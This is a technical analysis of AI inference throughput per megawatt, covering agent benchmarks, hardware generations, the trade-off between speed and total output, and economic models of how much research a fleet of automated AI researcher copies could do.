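Agent benchmarks often report total tokens per second, which include cached input. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, vLLM reports 83,000 total tokens per second per chip, on 12 GB300 chips that served 256 sessions at 58 tokens per second (90th percentile, so most output arrived faster). Multiplying by the output share gives the figure that N needs:

output tokens per second = total tokens per second × O / (I + O)

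I and O are the average input and output tokens per request. Medians understate the output share because a small number of long replies contain much of the output. For the DeepSeek runs, the medians give an output share of 0.47%. The published percentiles for those runs closely fit a log-normal distribution with averages of about 130,000 input and 970 output tokens. These averages put the output share at 0.74%, which gives about 615 output tokens per second per chip.

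Prices provide a check on the 0.74% output share. vLLM calculates that the same traffic, 3.59 billion tokens an hour on the 12 chips, would cost $2,926 an hour on Claude Opus 5. If 96% of the input is cached, the input costs about $2,430, and the remaining money pays for 20 million output tokens, or 0.56% of the total. If 98% is cached, it pays for 33 million, or 0.93%. The project says only that the achievable hit rate is above 96%, so the check gives a range, which includes 0.74%.

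The table applies the price method, with hit rates of 96% and 98%, to DeepSeek V4 Pro and the much larger Kimi K3. It uses SemiAnalysis' figure of 472 GB300 chips per facility megawatt. Quilici and colleagues use Kimi K3 as an open stand-in for Anthropic's largest models, which they believe have a similar number of parameters.

| Model | Total parameters | Sessions per chip | Total tokens per second per chip | Output tokens per second per chip | T per facility megawatt |
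|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 58 tokens per second per stream | 1.6 trillion | 21 | 83,000 | 460–770 | 220,000–360,000 |
| Kimi K3, 63 tokens per second per stream | 2.8 trillion | 3 | 11,800 | 54–97 | 26,000–46,000 |

With an output share of 0.74%, T for DeepSeek V4 Pro is about 290,000 output tokens per second per megawatt, or 3.4 joules of facility energy per output token. Epoch AI's model gave 74,000 tokens per second per megawatt for the smaller Kimi K2.6 with 128,000 tokens of uncached input, so caching matters more here than model size. The Kimi K3 result is close to the earlier estimate of 42,000 for a large closed model with 25,000 tokens of fresh input.

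N comes out more than a hundred times too large if total throughput isn't first converted to output tokens. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* lists 71,955 tokens per second per chip on AgentX at 50 tokens per second per user. Dividing that by the middle value of r, 78 tokens per second, would give 920 researcher-equivalents per chip. Only about 530 of the 71,955 tokens are output, which is enough for 7 researcher-equivalents.

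The long inputs also affect r. The earlier estimates that started from dollars assumed that an agent reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, which gave a cost of $60 per million output tokens. The AgentX averages imply that it reads 134. With 97% of that input cached, a million output tokens costs about $110, which would lower the estimates of r from the gotree and NanoGPT work by about 45%.

### Counting agents per megawatt

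AgentPerf counts agents directly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models and hardware, had open models fix issues in public code repositories and recorded the sessions. The benchmark replays these sessions and adds simulated agents until the system responds too slowly. In NVIDIA's account of the first results, from June 2026, the slowest tier requires that three-quarters of requests run at 30 tokens per second or faster. It also requires that 95% of requests get their first token within 10 seconds. These are the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

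| | GB300 rack system | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per megawatt, as published | 61,400 | 2,600 |
| Agents per chip | 57.5 | 1.4 |
| Implied power per chip | 0.94 kW | 0.54 kW |

The last row divides the number of agents per chip by the number per megawatt, which gives the power per chip. The GB300 figure is below the 2.12 kilowatts of facility power that the chip takes, so the published megawatt must cover less than the whole site. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) confirms that it covers only the power that the chips and their memory draw during the test, and excludes host processors, networking and cooling.

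At 472 chips per facility megawatt, 57.5 agents per chip come to about 27,100 agents, 44% of the published figure.

Some of the 41-fold difference per chip between the GB300 and the H200 comes from how well each system was tuned. NVIDIA submitted its own GB300 configuration, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 configuration and says it may have more room for improvement.

AgentPerf's sessions are also much shorter than AgentX's. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens, with a mean of about 27,000. The mean AgentX input for DeepSeek V4 Pro is nearly five times as long. Shorter inputs take less memory and less time to read, so more agents fit on each chip. The vLLM run's 21 sessions per chip equal about 10,100 per facility megawatt, a little over a third of the AgentPerf figure.

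The vLLM run was also about twice as fast per stream, but speed probably explains only a small part of the gap. On B300 chips, slowing AgentX from 50 to 30 tokens per second per user raises total throughput by 22%. The vLLM run also used software with three more months of improvements, so the gap would probably be wider with equal software.

An agent generates output only part of the time. In the vLLM run, each chip produced 615 output tokens per second across 21 sessions, or about 29 per session, although most streams ran at 58 or faster. On average, a session kept less than half a stream busy.

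For the same reason, AgentPerf doesn't give an exact value for T. If its 27,100 agents wrote continuously at 30 tokens per second, T would be about 810,000. If they wrote half the time, it would be about 400,000. AgentPerf's tool calls are short, so the true value may be closer to the upper figure. The speed is also uncertain, because Artificial Analysis' launch announcement gives 20 tokens per second for the slowest tier, while NVIDIA gives 30. At 20, the upper figure falls to 540,000.

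### Processors for tool calls

Both benchmarks simulate tool calls by pausing for as long as the tools would take. The median pause is about one second in AgentPerf and 3.84 seconds in AgentX. About 10% of AgentX's pauses last over a minute, probably because the agent was waiting for a person. Neither benchmark runs the tools, so neither measures the processor power they need. Artificial Analysis plans to add such a test. NVIDIA's early AgentX results for Vera Rubin also leave out processor performance for tool calls, according to IT Brief New Zealand.

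The power used by tools depends on how many processor cores they keep busy, as a rough calculation shows. At 58 tokens per second, a median reply of 413 tokens takes about 7 seconds to write. With a 3.84-second pause for tools after each reply, an agent spends about 35% of its time on them, so about 3,500 of the 10,100 sessions per megawatt would be running a tool at any moment. If a busy core uses 5 watts and each tool keeps one core busy, the total is 18 kilowatts, or about 2% of the megawatt. With 16 busy cores per tool, it is 280 kilowatts. Agents that mostly read and edit files would therefore hardly change the session count, but agents that compile large programs or process data could take more than a quarter of the megawatt.

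The host processors already move cache entries in and out of memory and convert each request's text into tokens, and this work grows with session length. On one set of AgentX sessions, converting the whole session record at every turn took 185.1 milliseconds on average. NVIDIA's serving software cut this to 11.3 milliseconds by converting only the part that had changed.

### Long waits

While an agent waits for a tool, its cache takes up memory that another session could use. For a wait of a few seconds, keeping the cache on the chip is the most efficient choice. AgentX caps every pause at five minutes, which is also how long Anthropic keeps a cache by default.

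Research agents may wait hours for a model to train, and the server will probably delete the cache in that time. At median values, a session makes 43 requests and sends about 3.8 million input tokens. With a 96% cache hit rate, about 150,000 of those tokens are fresh. Losing the cache once adds about 84,000 fresh tokens, so one long wait raises the session's fresh input by more than half. Copying the cache to disk would avoid this, but AgentX does not yet test disk storage. An agent could also write a short summary of its work before the wait and restart from it.

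### Bursts of subagents

About 44% of the 393 AgentX sessions started at least one subagent, with a median of four in those sessions. Half of the subagents finished within 2.27 minutes. A subagent often begins with fresh context, so its first request needs a full prefill, as SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* notes. When several start together, they delay the first tokens of other sessions and can push the main agent's cache out of memory. Because subagents can run at the same time, a benchmark count of 50 agents can mean more than 50 requests at once.

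Operators can limit the slowdown from long inputs by processing them in small pieces. On B300 chips, vLLM capped each request at 512 input tokens per step so that short turns could join every batch. This raised total throughput by up to 93% and made the slower streams about 2.3 times as fast, but long requests took longer to return their first token.

When SGLang, another open-source serving program, reserved some steps for decode alone, its output throughput on AgentX rose by 141%, but the median wait for a first token went from 36.5 to 59 seconds. A person at a keyboard would not accept that wait, and it also slows an unattended agent, which would spend about 42 minutes waiting for first tokens over 43 requests in a row, instead of 26.

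## Speed of each copy against total output per watt

The same megawatt can run many slow agents or a few fast ones. This choice sets the value of s in the formula and can change T(s) by a factor of 30 on the same hardware.

A larger batch spreads the cost of reading the weights over more tokens, but the extra requests lengthen each decode step and slow every stream. Epoch AI's formula for Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack gives the size of both effects on perfect hardware, for requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens:

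| Requests in the batch | Time per step, milliseconds | Tokens per second per stream | Output tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.30 | 770 | 667,000 |
| 3,000 | 4.50 | 220 | 667,000 |

Up to the limit of 869 requests, the rack gains far more output than each stream loses in speed.

Real chips fall far short of these speeds at small batch sizes. SemiAnalysis calculates that an eight-chip B200 server has enough memory bandwidth to generate about 3,000 tokens per second for a single GLM-5 request. The fastest result from ordinary serving software was 181 tokens per second, on a GB300 rack with 8,000-token inputs. Most of the gap comes from latency. The software launches thousands of small GPU programs, called kernels, one after another, and each launch takes time even if the kernel does little work. A large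 batch spreads that time over many tokens. Memory bandwidth per GPU grows two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency has not improved.

### The two ends of the curve

The throughput–speed curve, which plots a system's total output against the speed of each stream, is flat at the slow end. In SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, a GB300 chip running DeepSeek V4 Pro processes about 10,000 tokens per second in total, whether each user gets 13 tokens per second or 18. Slowing the streams from 18 to 13 therefore lets the chip run more of them but doesn't increase total output.

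At the fast end, each further gain in speed cuts total output by a larger share. SemiAnalysis reports that a GB200 chip running agent sessions with the same model processes 30,098 tokens per second when each user gets 111 per second. A second SemiAnalysis comparison reports 13,108 at 169 per user and 4,252 at 227. Raising the speed by 52% therefore cuts total output by 56%, and raising it by another 34% cuts the remaining output by 68%.

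In a SemiAnalysis example that covers most of the range, raising the speed per user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cuts throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200 tokens per second. Throughput falls about 30-fold for a tenfold gain in speed. The number of streams is throughput divided by speed per user, so it falls about 300-fold.

The throughput figures probably include input tokens, as SemiAnalysis' other results for GLM-5 do. The table assumes eight input tokens per output token, 472,000 GB300 chips per gigawatt and a load factor of 1. If the throughput figures count only output, the site would produce nine times as many output tokens and run nine times as many streams as the table shows. The ratios would stay the same, because every request in such a test has the same mix of input and output.

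| One gigawatt | Slow end | Fast end |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per stream | 25 | 260 |
| Output tokens per second | 310 million | 10 million |
| Streams | 12 million | 40,000 |
| Relative work | 100% | 3.4% |
| Joules per output token | 3.2 | 95 |

### A frontier-size model on agent sessions

SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* lists throughput on AgentX at five speeds for Kimi K3, the open stand-in for the largest closed models. The last three columns of the table below convert those figures using 535,000 GB200 chips per gigawatt and the 0.74% output share estimated earlier for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

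| Tokens per second per stream | Total tokens per second per chip | T per facility megawatt | Streams per gigawatt | Joules per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6,234 | 24,700 | 820,000 | 41 |
| 50 | 4,579 | 18,100 | 360,000 | 55 |
| 75 | 3,152 | 12,500 | 170,000 | 80 |
| 100 | 2,273 | 9,000 | 90,000 | 110 |
| 150 | 1,247 | 4,900 | 33,000 | 200 |

Making each stream five times as fast, from 30 to 150 tokens per second, cuts a site's total output to about a fifth. Over this range, output is roughly inversely proportional to speed, so the number of streams falls roughly with the square of speed. For a fixed r, N is proportional to output, so the site also runs about a fifth as many researcher-equivalents.

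These curves come from a limited number of test runs, and the values between measured points can mislead. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 744B — GB200 NVL72 vs GB300 NVL72* (2026) interpolates between its measurements, and shows the GB200 system serving about 46 sessions at 187 tokens per second and about 5 at 240. MLCommons (2026), the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, draws steps between its measurements instead, because performance is so non-linear that interpolation can suggest levels no system reached.

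Better software and hardware can shift the whole curve, but rarely by the same amount everywhere. Speculative decoding, for example, helps most at small batch sizes, where the chips have spare arithmetic capacity. At very large batch sizes, the extra work of checking drafted tokens can outweigh the savings.

### One request at a time on ordinary chips

TileRT is an open-source program designed to reduce the latency of launching kernels. It compiles a whole model in advance into one program that stays on the chip, so loading data, computing and communicating can overlap. It also gives chips different jobs. In one version of GLM-5, one chip selects which parts of the context matter while the other seven do the main attention work.

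TileRT reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200 chips with 8,000 input tokens, according to SemiAnalysis, and 494 with 1,000. But each group of decode chips serves only one request at a time. Counting input tokens, throughput was about 160 tokens per second per chip, compared with 240 per chip for a GB300 rack that served 12 requests at 154 tokens per second each.

Based on eight input tokens per output token and each chip's facility power, TileRT uses about 120 joules per output token and the GB300 rack uses about 80. A gigawatt would run about 24,000 TileRT streams or 82,000 of the slower GB300 streams. TileRT's streams use about 50% more energy per token but are 2.2 times as fast, a speed the ordinary software could not reach.

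Judging by the throughput figure, each TileRT stream occupies about 19 chips, although only eight of them decode. Most of the others probably handle prefill, and an operator could share them among many streams. Xiaomi and Z.ai already sell fast versions of their models that run on TileRT. TileRT supports few models so far because engineers have to rework much of the compiled program when a model's attention or routing changes.

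### Weights in on-chip memory

Cerebras and Groq design chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory, which removes most of the delay in fetching them. A Cerebras CS-3 is a single processor the size of a silicon wafer. It has 44 gigabytes of on-chip memory and can read 21 petabytes per second, about 36 times the memory bandwidth of a whole GB200 rack.

Each wafer has little memory, so an operator has to spread a large model over many of them before serving anyone. Kimi K2.6's weights alone would fill 12 wafers, and Kimi K3's would fill 34 at 4-bit precision. Kimi K2.6 also needs 35 kilobytes of cache per token, so a wafer holding only cache would have room for about 14 agent sessions of 88,000 tokens.

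Energy figures for these systems are scarce. NVIDIA sells a rack of Groq chips, Groq 3 LPX, to work alongside Vera Rubin. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, NVIDIA says the platform can deliver 400 tokens per second per user on trillion-parameter models and 35 times the GB200's throughput per megawatt on agent work, but nobody has independently benchmarked either figure. The 35-fold gain can't be converted into joules per token without knowing the speed at which it applies.

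An operator that buys specialized chips also fixes the split between fast and ordinary service at the time of purchase, whereas one with only GPUs can change the split in software from hour to hour. SemiAnalysis thinks this flexibility will matter more to most buyers than the highest possible speed. A lab that runs slow agents overnight and fast ones while its researchers are at work would benefit from it.

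### Vera Rubin's gains per megawatt

A Vera Rubin chip has about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth of a GB200 and five times its 4-bit arithmetic capacity, according to vLLM (2026). Published gains over Blackwell range from about 2 to 30 times, largely because the tests use different speeds, models and baselines.

| Test | Workload | Speed per user | Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, July | DeepSeek R1, 8,000 input tokens | up to 100 | about 2× GB300 per megawatt |
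| CoreWeave, July | Same | about 200 | about 4× GB300 per megawatt |
| CoreWeave, July | Same | 300 | 5.4× GB300 per megawatt |
| NVIDIA, August | DeepSeek V4 Pro, agent sessions | 160 | up to 30× GB300 per megawatt |
| vLLM, October | Agent sessions | matched | 7.8× GB200 per chip |
| MLPerf Endpoints, November | Kimi K3, agent sessions | at least 50 | 11× GB300 per kilowatt |

The cloud company CoreWeave took the July measurements on a pre-production rack. It reported a tenfold gain, but over a GB200 baseline with 2025 software. The table's gains over GB300 come from SemiAnalysis, which compared the measurements with its own July 2026 results. The 5.4-fold gain is at the highest speed GB300 can reach, where GB300 produces very little output. Only Rubin reaches 350 tokens per second, where it produces 70,703 output tokens per second per megawatt, or 14 joules per token.

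NVIDIA measured the 30-fold gain itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the result when NVIDIA published it, as *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* acknowledges. The comparison point also favors Rubin, because GB300's throughput drops sharply as the speed for each user rises. On the same model, it falls from 88,840 tokens per second per chip at 90 tokens per second per user to 20,218 at 155, according to SemiAnalysis. A multiple of GB300's output also goes out of date as GB300's software improves. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that output per watt on DeepSeek V4 rose by up to five times in one month.

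The 7.8-fold gain in October is per chip. SemiAnalysis' cost and throughput figures imply that each Rubin chip needs about 3.35 kilowatts of facility power, compared with 1.87 for a GB200, so the gain per megawatt is about 4.3-fold.

MLPerf Inference provides an outside check. In its September round, Rubin was 95% faster than GB300 on DeepSeek R1, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* reports a best-case speedup of 3.7 times, which vLLM says was on a model that also handles images. Neither figure is adjusted for power.

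The November test, MLPerf Endpoints, is the closest to research work. It replays coding sessions and office workflows whose median context grows from about 30,000 tokens to 200,000. NVIDIA (2026) reports these results for Kimi K3:

| | Vera Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 | 48 |
| Requests at once | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user, including the wait for the first token | 50.4 | 56.2 |
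| Output tokens per second, whole system | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power, kilowatts | 100.89 | 60 |
| Output tokens per second per kilowatt | 410 | 37 |

The throughput here must be output only, because 1,024 requests at 50.4 tokens per second come to about 52,000 tokens per second, not far above the 41,414 measured. With the same allowances for networking, storage and cooling as in the earlier rack estimates, T is about 308,000 output tokens per second per facility megawatt for Rubin and 24,000 for GB300. Rubin therefore uses 3.2 joules per output token and GB300 uses 41. A gigawatt would run about 6 million Rubin streams at this speed, or 430,000 on GB300.

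MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result is provisional. The GB300 system also ran faster than the test required, and a slower run might have produced more total output. In the vLLM test described earlier, GB300 chips produced 54 to 97 output tokens per second on Kimi K3, compared with 46 here. Compared with the vLLM result, Rubin's gain per megawatt would be about 7 to 12 times, though the workloads differ.

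Memory capacity may explain much of the gain. SemiAnalysis found that after loading Kimi K3, an eight-chip B300 server had room for only 3.25 million cached tokens. Once it served more than eight sessions, its cache hit rate fell below 10%, though 95% was possible. A server this short of memory can't use a large batch, even if its users accept slow output.

### What customers pay for speed

Several labs now sell "fast modes", which serve the same model more quickly at a higher price. In July, SemiAnalysis put the speed of fast modes on frontier models at roughly 100 tokens per second. Some customers value speed enough to pay for it, but the cost of providing it can't be read from the price. SemiAnalysis suggests that fast modes may earn higher gross margins than ordinary service, in which case the premium overstates the extra cost.

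Serving costs are a better guide than prices. SemiAnalysis estimates that serving a million tokens on Kimi K3, counting input tokens, costs $0.083 when each user gets 30 tokens per second, $0.11 at 50, $0.23 at 100 and $0.41 at 150. Doubling the speed from 50 to 100 roughly doubles the cost, so a lab that charged more than twice as much for it would be earning an extra margin.

These costs are mostly for chips, not electricity. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB200's 1.87 kilowatts cost about 15 cents an hour, or 8% of the $1.86 an hour that SemiAnalysis uses for the chip. On one type of chip, the cost per token still rises by the same factor as the provisioned energy per token, because the chip's provisioned power and hourly cost are the same at every speed. Between types of chip, cost and energy per token don't change by the same factor. A Rubin chip costs $3.57 an hour to own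 and operate, against $1.84 for a GB200. The GB200 costs only about 1.5 times as much per token as Rubin at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, but about 3 times as much at 200 to 250.

### How fast a copy can run

Humans think at about 8.4 tokens per second, by Epoch AI's conversion. The last column of the table shows how many researcher-hours of work one stream does in an hour at each speed, which is the speed divided by 78 tokens per second, the middle value of r.

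| Model and system | Tokens per second | Multiple of human thought | Researcher-hours per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary service | 40–45 | 5 | 0.5–0.6 |
| Fast modes on frontier models | about 100 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion parameters, GB300 rack | 215 | 26 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters, Blackwell racks | 285 | 34 | 3.7 |
| GLM-5, 744 billion parameters, TileRT on eight B200s | 340 | 40 | 4.4 |
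| DeepSeek R1, 671 billion parameters, Vera Rubin rack | 350 | 42 | 4.5 |
| Trillion-parameter models, Groq 3 LPX (NVIDIA's claim) | 400 | 48 | 5.1 |

The Kimi K3 limit comes from NVIDIA's AgentX results. The GLM-5 and DeepSeek R1 speeds are for requests with 8,000 input tokens, so agent sessions with longer contexts would probably run more slowly. Larger models also tend to run more slowly, and the strongest closed models may be as large as Kimi K3. Even at 215 tokens per second, which is 26 times as fast as a person thinks, a copy works less than three times as fast as a researcher if it needs 78 output tokens to do one second of the researcher's work.

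These speeds also leave out the wait before the first token, which matters a great deal to agents because their replies are short. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* describes a measure that includes it:

end-to-end speed = output tokens / (wait for first token + output tokens / s)

If a 413-token reply starts after a four-second wait and is then generated at 150 tokens per second, its end-to-end speed is 61 tokens per second. Doubling the generation speed to 300 raises the end-to-end speed only to 77, about 25% more. Halving the wait instead raises it to 87, so an operator who wants faster agents may do better to use the power for prefill.

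## Whether ten copies equal one copy ten times faster

In the head count N, ten copies that each write 50 tokens per second count as the same amount of research as one copy that writes 500. If they were the same, a lab would have no reason to run fast copies, since slow copies produce more tokens per megawatt. Fast copies are worth their extra energy only if research grows less than proportionally with the number of researchers.

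### Numbers and speed

Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that doubling the inputs to research need not double its pace, because two teams may make the same discovery. Two identical factories, by contrast, make twice as many goods as one. Extra researchers help only if a lab can split the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. Some steps must also happen in sequence. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because that takes several rounds of finding, building and testing improvements.

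If only thinking takes time, a researcher who thinks twice as fast completes the same steps in the same order in half the time, doubling their output. The extra speed adds no duplicated work and no new colleagues to coordinate with.

Economists often describe the effect of numbers with an exponent, λ. The output of n researchers working at once grows as n to the power λ. If every extra researcher adds as much as the last, λ is 1, and if they duplicate or delay each other, it is lower. The effective labor of a fleet, L, is then

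L = s × n^λ

L is how fast a single copy would have to run to do as much research as the whole fleet. Ten copies equal one copy running 2 times as fast if λ is 0.3, 3.2 times as fast if it is 0.5, and 5 times as fast if it is 0.7. They equal one copy running 10 times as fast only if λ is 1, which makes L proportional to N.

### The best speed for a fixed amount of power

A site runs n = P × T(s) × U / s streams. Substituting this into the formula for L gives

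L = s^(1−λ) × (P × T(s) × U)^λ

Raising the speed by 1% raises the first factor by about (1 − λ)%. If it also costs e% of throughput, the second factor falls by about λ × e%. More speed therefore pays as long as

e < (1 − λ) / λ

In the SemiAnalysis example that went from 25 to 260 tokens per second per user, each 1% increase in speed reduced throughput by about 1.4% on average.

| λ | Most throughput worth giving up for 1% more speed | Effective labor at 260 tokens per second, relative to 25 |
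|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3% | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.43% | 0.2 |

These multiples are calculated from one measured curve and assumed values of λ, and are not published estimates. The first gains in speed reduce throughput less than the average gain does. The next table repeats the calculation for the agent sessions on Kimi K3, where the throughput lost to speed rises steadily.

| Tokens per second per stream | Throughput lost per 1% of speed, since the row above | L if λ = 0.3 | L if λ = 0.5 | L if λ = 0.7 |
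|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.60% | 1.30 | 1.11 | 0.94 |
| 75 | 0.92% | 1.55 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 1.14% | 1.72 | 1.10 | 0.71 |
| 150 | 1.48% | 1.90 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

If λ is 0.5, the best speed is about 75 tokens per second, but the choice hardly matters because every speed in the table gives a result within about 12% of the best. The lab should run its copies at 150 or faster if λ is 0.3, and at 30 or slower if λ is 0.7.

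### Estimates of λ

The history of AI research doesn't reveal λ directly. In the usual growth model, progress speeds up with research effort to the power λ and slows down as good ideas get harder to find, at a rate set by a second exponent, β. When progress and effort both grow steadily, the ratio of their growth rates equals λ / β. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) assume in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the ratio 1. A λ of 0.3 with a β of 0.3 fits those growth rates as well as 0.7 with 0.7.

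Even the ratio is uncertain because the inputs are hard to measure. For language models, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* uses the number of published papers on natural language processing as a proxy for the number of researchers. Frontier labs don't publish much of their work, so this probably misses many of the relevant researchers.

Forecasters usually choose a λ between 0.4 and 0.7, largely by judgment. A λ of 0.4 implies that 1,000 researchers do only as much as one researcher working 16 times as fast, which seems too low for a whole lab. It also implies that 1,000 researchers do as much as 100 working 2.5 times as fast, which is easier to believe. One exponent probably can't describe teams of every size.

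These values come from experience with people, and copies of one model could do better or worse. New copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs, with no training period. But they also share biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and the physicist Niels Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

In *EdgeBench*, one long run beat the best of six short separate runs, which hints that copies that don't cooperate achieve less than one copy working longer. The gap might have been smaller if the runs had shared their findings.

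Trammell also doubts that any fixed λ can hold for very large fleets. At any moment, the available tools for dividing and combining work limit how many researchers can be useful, and copies beyond that limit add nothing. One such tool is Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many agents on one project. Suppose the limit were 33,000 copies. A gigawatt of GB200 chips could run 820,000 copies of Kimi K3 at 30 tokens per second, but only 33,000 would be useful. Running only 33,000 copies at 150 tokens per second would produce five times as much research.

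According to Trammell, the value that determines how ten copies compare with one copy running ten times faster has "barely been studied". He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time. Comparing the groups' progress would show when additional agents start to duplicate work.

The value of λ will matter more as software improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they increase the number of automated researchers the same chips can run. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, cited in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, estimates that a million-fold rise in effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies, each thinking only 4 times as fast. That would multiply effective labor by about 500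 if λ is 0.7 but only 32 if it is 0.3, not counting the new copies' greater capability.

### Time spent waiting

Agents often have to wait for tools and experiments, and faster thinking doesn't shorten those waits. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the overall gain:

overall speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w) / x)

If an agent spends a share w of its time waiting, making it think x times faster lets it finish 1 / (w + (1 − w)/x) times as fast. An agent that waits half the time before the speedup and then thinks ten times faster finishes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast thinking, it would finish only twice as fast.

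In the median agent session described earlier, a reply takes about 7 seconds to write at 58 tokens per second, followed by a tool call of about 4 seconds. Writing ten times faster would make each turn about 2.4 times as fast. Training runs are a bigger obstacle. An agent that thinks for an hour between four-hour runs would work only about 20% faster.

Waiting wastes less of the gigawatt than this suggests, because other agents can use the chips in the meantime. The site runs more sessions, each of which makes slower progress. For the best speed, this multiplies the earlier limit by the share of time that an agent spends thinking:

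e < (1 − w) × (1 − λ) / λ

The share of time spent waiting, w, rises with speed because the thinking gets shorter while the waits stay the same length. Suppose agents on the Kimi K3 curve spend half their time waiting when they run at 50 tokens per second. The best speed then falls from 150 or more tokens per second to about 75 if λ is 0.3, and from about 75 to between 30 and 50 if λ is 0.5.

An agent can also start several experiments at once and work on one while the others run. It then chooses the later experiments without knowing the results of the earlier ones, so some will be redundant, as with extra copies. Parallel experiments also need more chips.

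### Chips for experiments

The gigawatt covers only the chips that run the researchers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments, meaning any training that didn't directly produce a public model, took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of research computing used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been 1% or less at the start.

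A large fleet could have very few chips per researcher. If the hypothetical site with 500,000 researcher-equivalents had a second gigawatt for experiments, it could run about 472,000 more GB300 chips, or about one per researcher-equivalent. Epoch AI's estimates for late 2025 imply that OpenAI had about 610,000 H100-equivalents for training and experiments, which is more than 60 for each of its fewer than 10,000 staff. A GB300 is faster than an H100, but by less than a factor of 60, so each researcher-equivalent would still have less compute than an OpenAI employee had.

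Some evidence suggests that human researchers at the labs already have more experiments to run than their chips can handle. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its newest class of models, and the computing allocated to that class for reinforcement learning fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing. A backlog of experiments would explain this, though OpenAI's chips may simply be easy to reassign. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record that month, but OpenAI's supply of chips had grown as well. OpenAI calls computing "another gating factor" that may become more important over time.

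How much this limits a fleet depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard formula, research effort F depends on computing for experiments, K, and labor, L:

F = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

The weight γ sets how much computing counts. If σ is above 1, extra labor can make up for scarce chips. If σ is 0, the scarcer input limits the pace, and adding more of the other doesn't help.

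Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using changes in the ratio of computing to staff as chips became cheaper relative to wages. With raw computing, they found a σ of 2.58, which implies that labor and computing are good substitutes. They then measured computing by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the largest models. Because those models grew so fast, each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, and the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

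If an automated lab's labor rises 100-fold while its computing for experiments stays the same, and labor and computing start out equally important, the effect depends on σ. Research effort rises about 35-fold if σ is 2.58, before any penalty for duplicated work, but doesn't rise at all if σ is 0.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on each lab's research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, σ would not be affected, but a ratio that changed over time could badly distort the near-zero estimate. They also treated all labor as the same. Labs in those years couldn't hire people who think ten times as fast, so the data don't show whether speed could replace chips.

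### What AI researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The researchers considered a company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee and each copy thinks 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labor. In this scenario, computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate, and the copies run on their own extra chips, much like the separate gigawatt in this report.

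| Researcher | Progress with the copies | Speedup of experiments if they never had bugs | Speedup from better experiment design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years' worth in 4 to 5 years | 1.3× | 1.15× |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 1.5× to 2× | Less than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 years | 2× to 5× | 2× to 4× |
| 4 | 10 years' worth in 3 to 4 years | 2× to 5× | 2× to 5× |
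| 5 | 10 years' worth in 1 to 2 years | 1.05× | 1.1× to 1.15× |

Overall, the researchers expected progress to be 2 to 20 times as fast. Duplicated work can't explain these low estimates, because a 30-fold speedup in thinking would give 30 times the progress even if the extra copies added nothing. By Amdahl's law, a twofold gain implies that faster thinking can't shorten about 48% of today's research time, while a 20-fold gain implies about 2%. Most of the researchers said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One also thought the copies might create work for each other, as in human companies, where the "pace of development actually slows down the more engineers you add".

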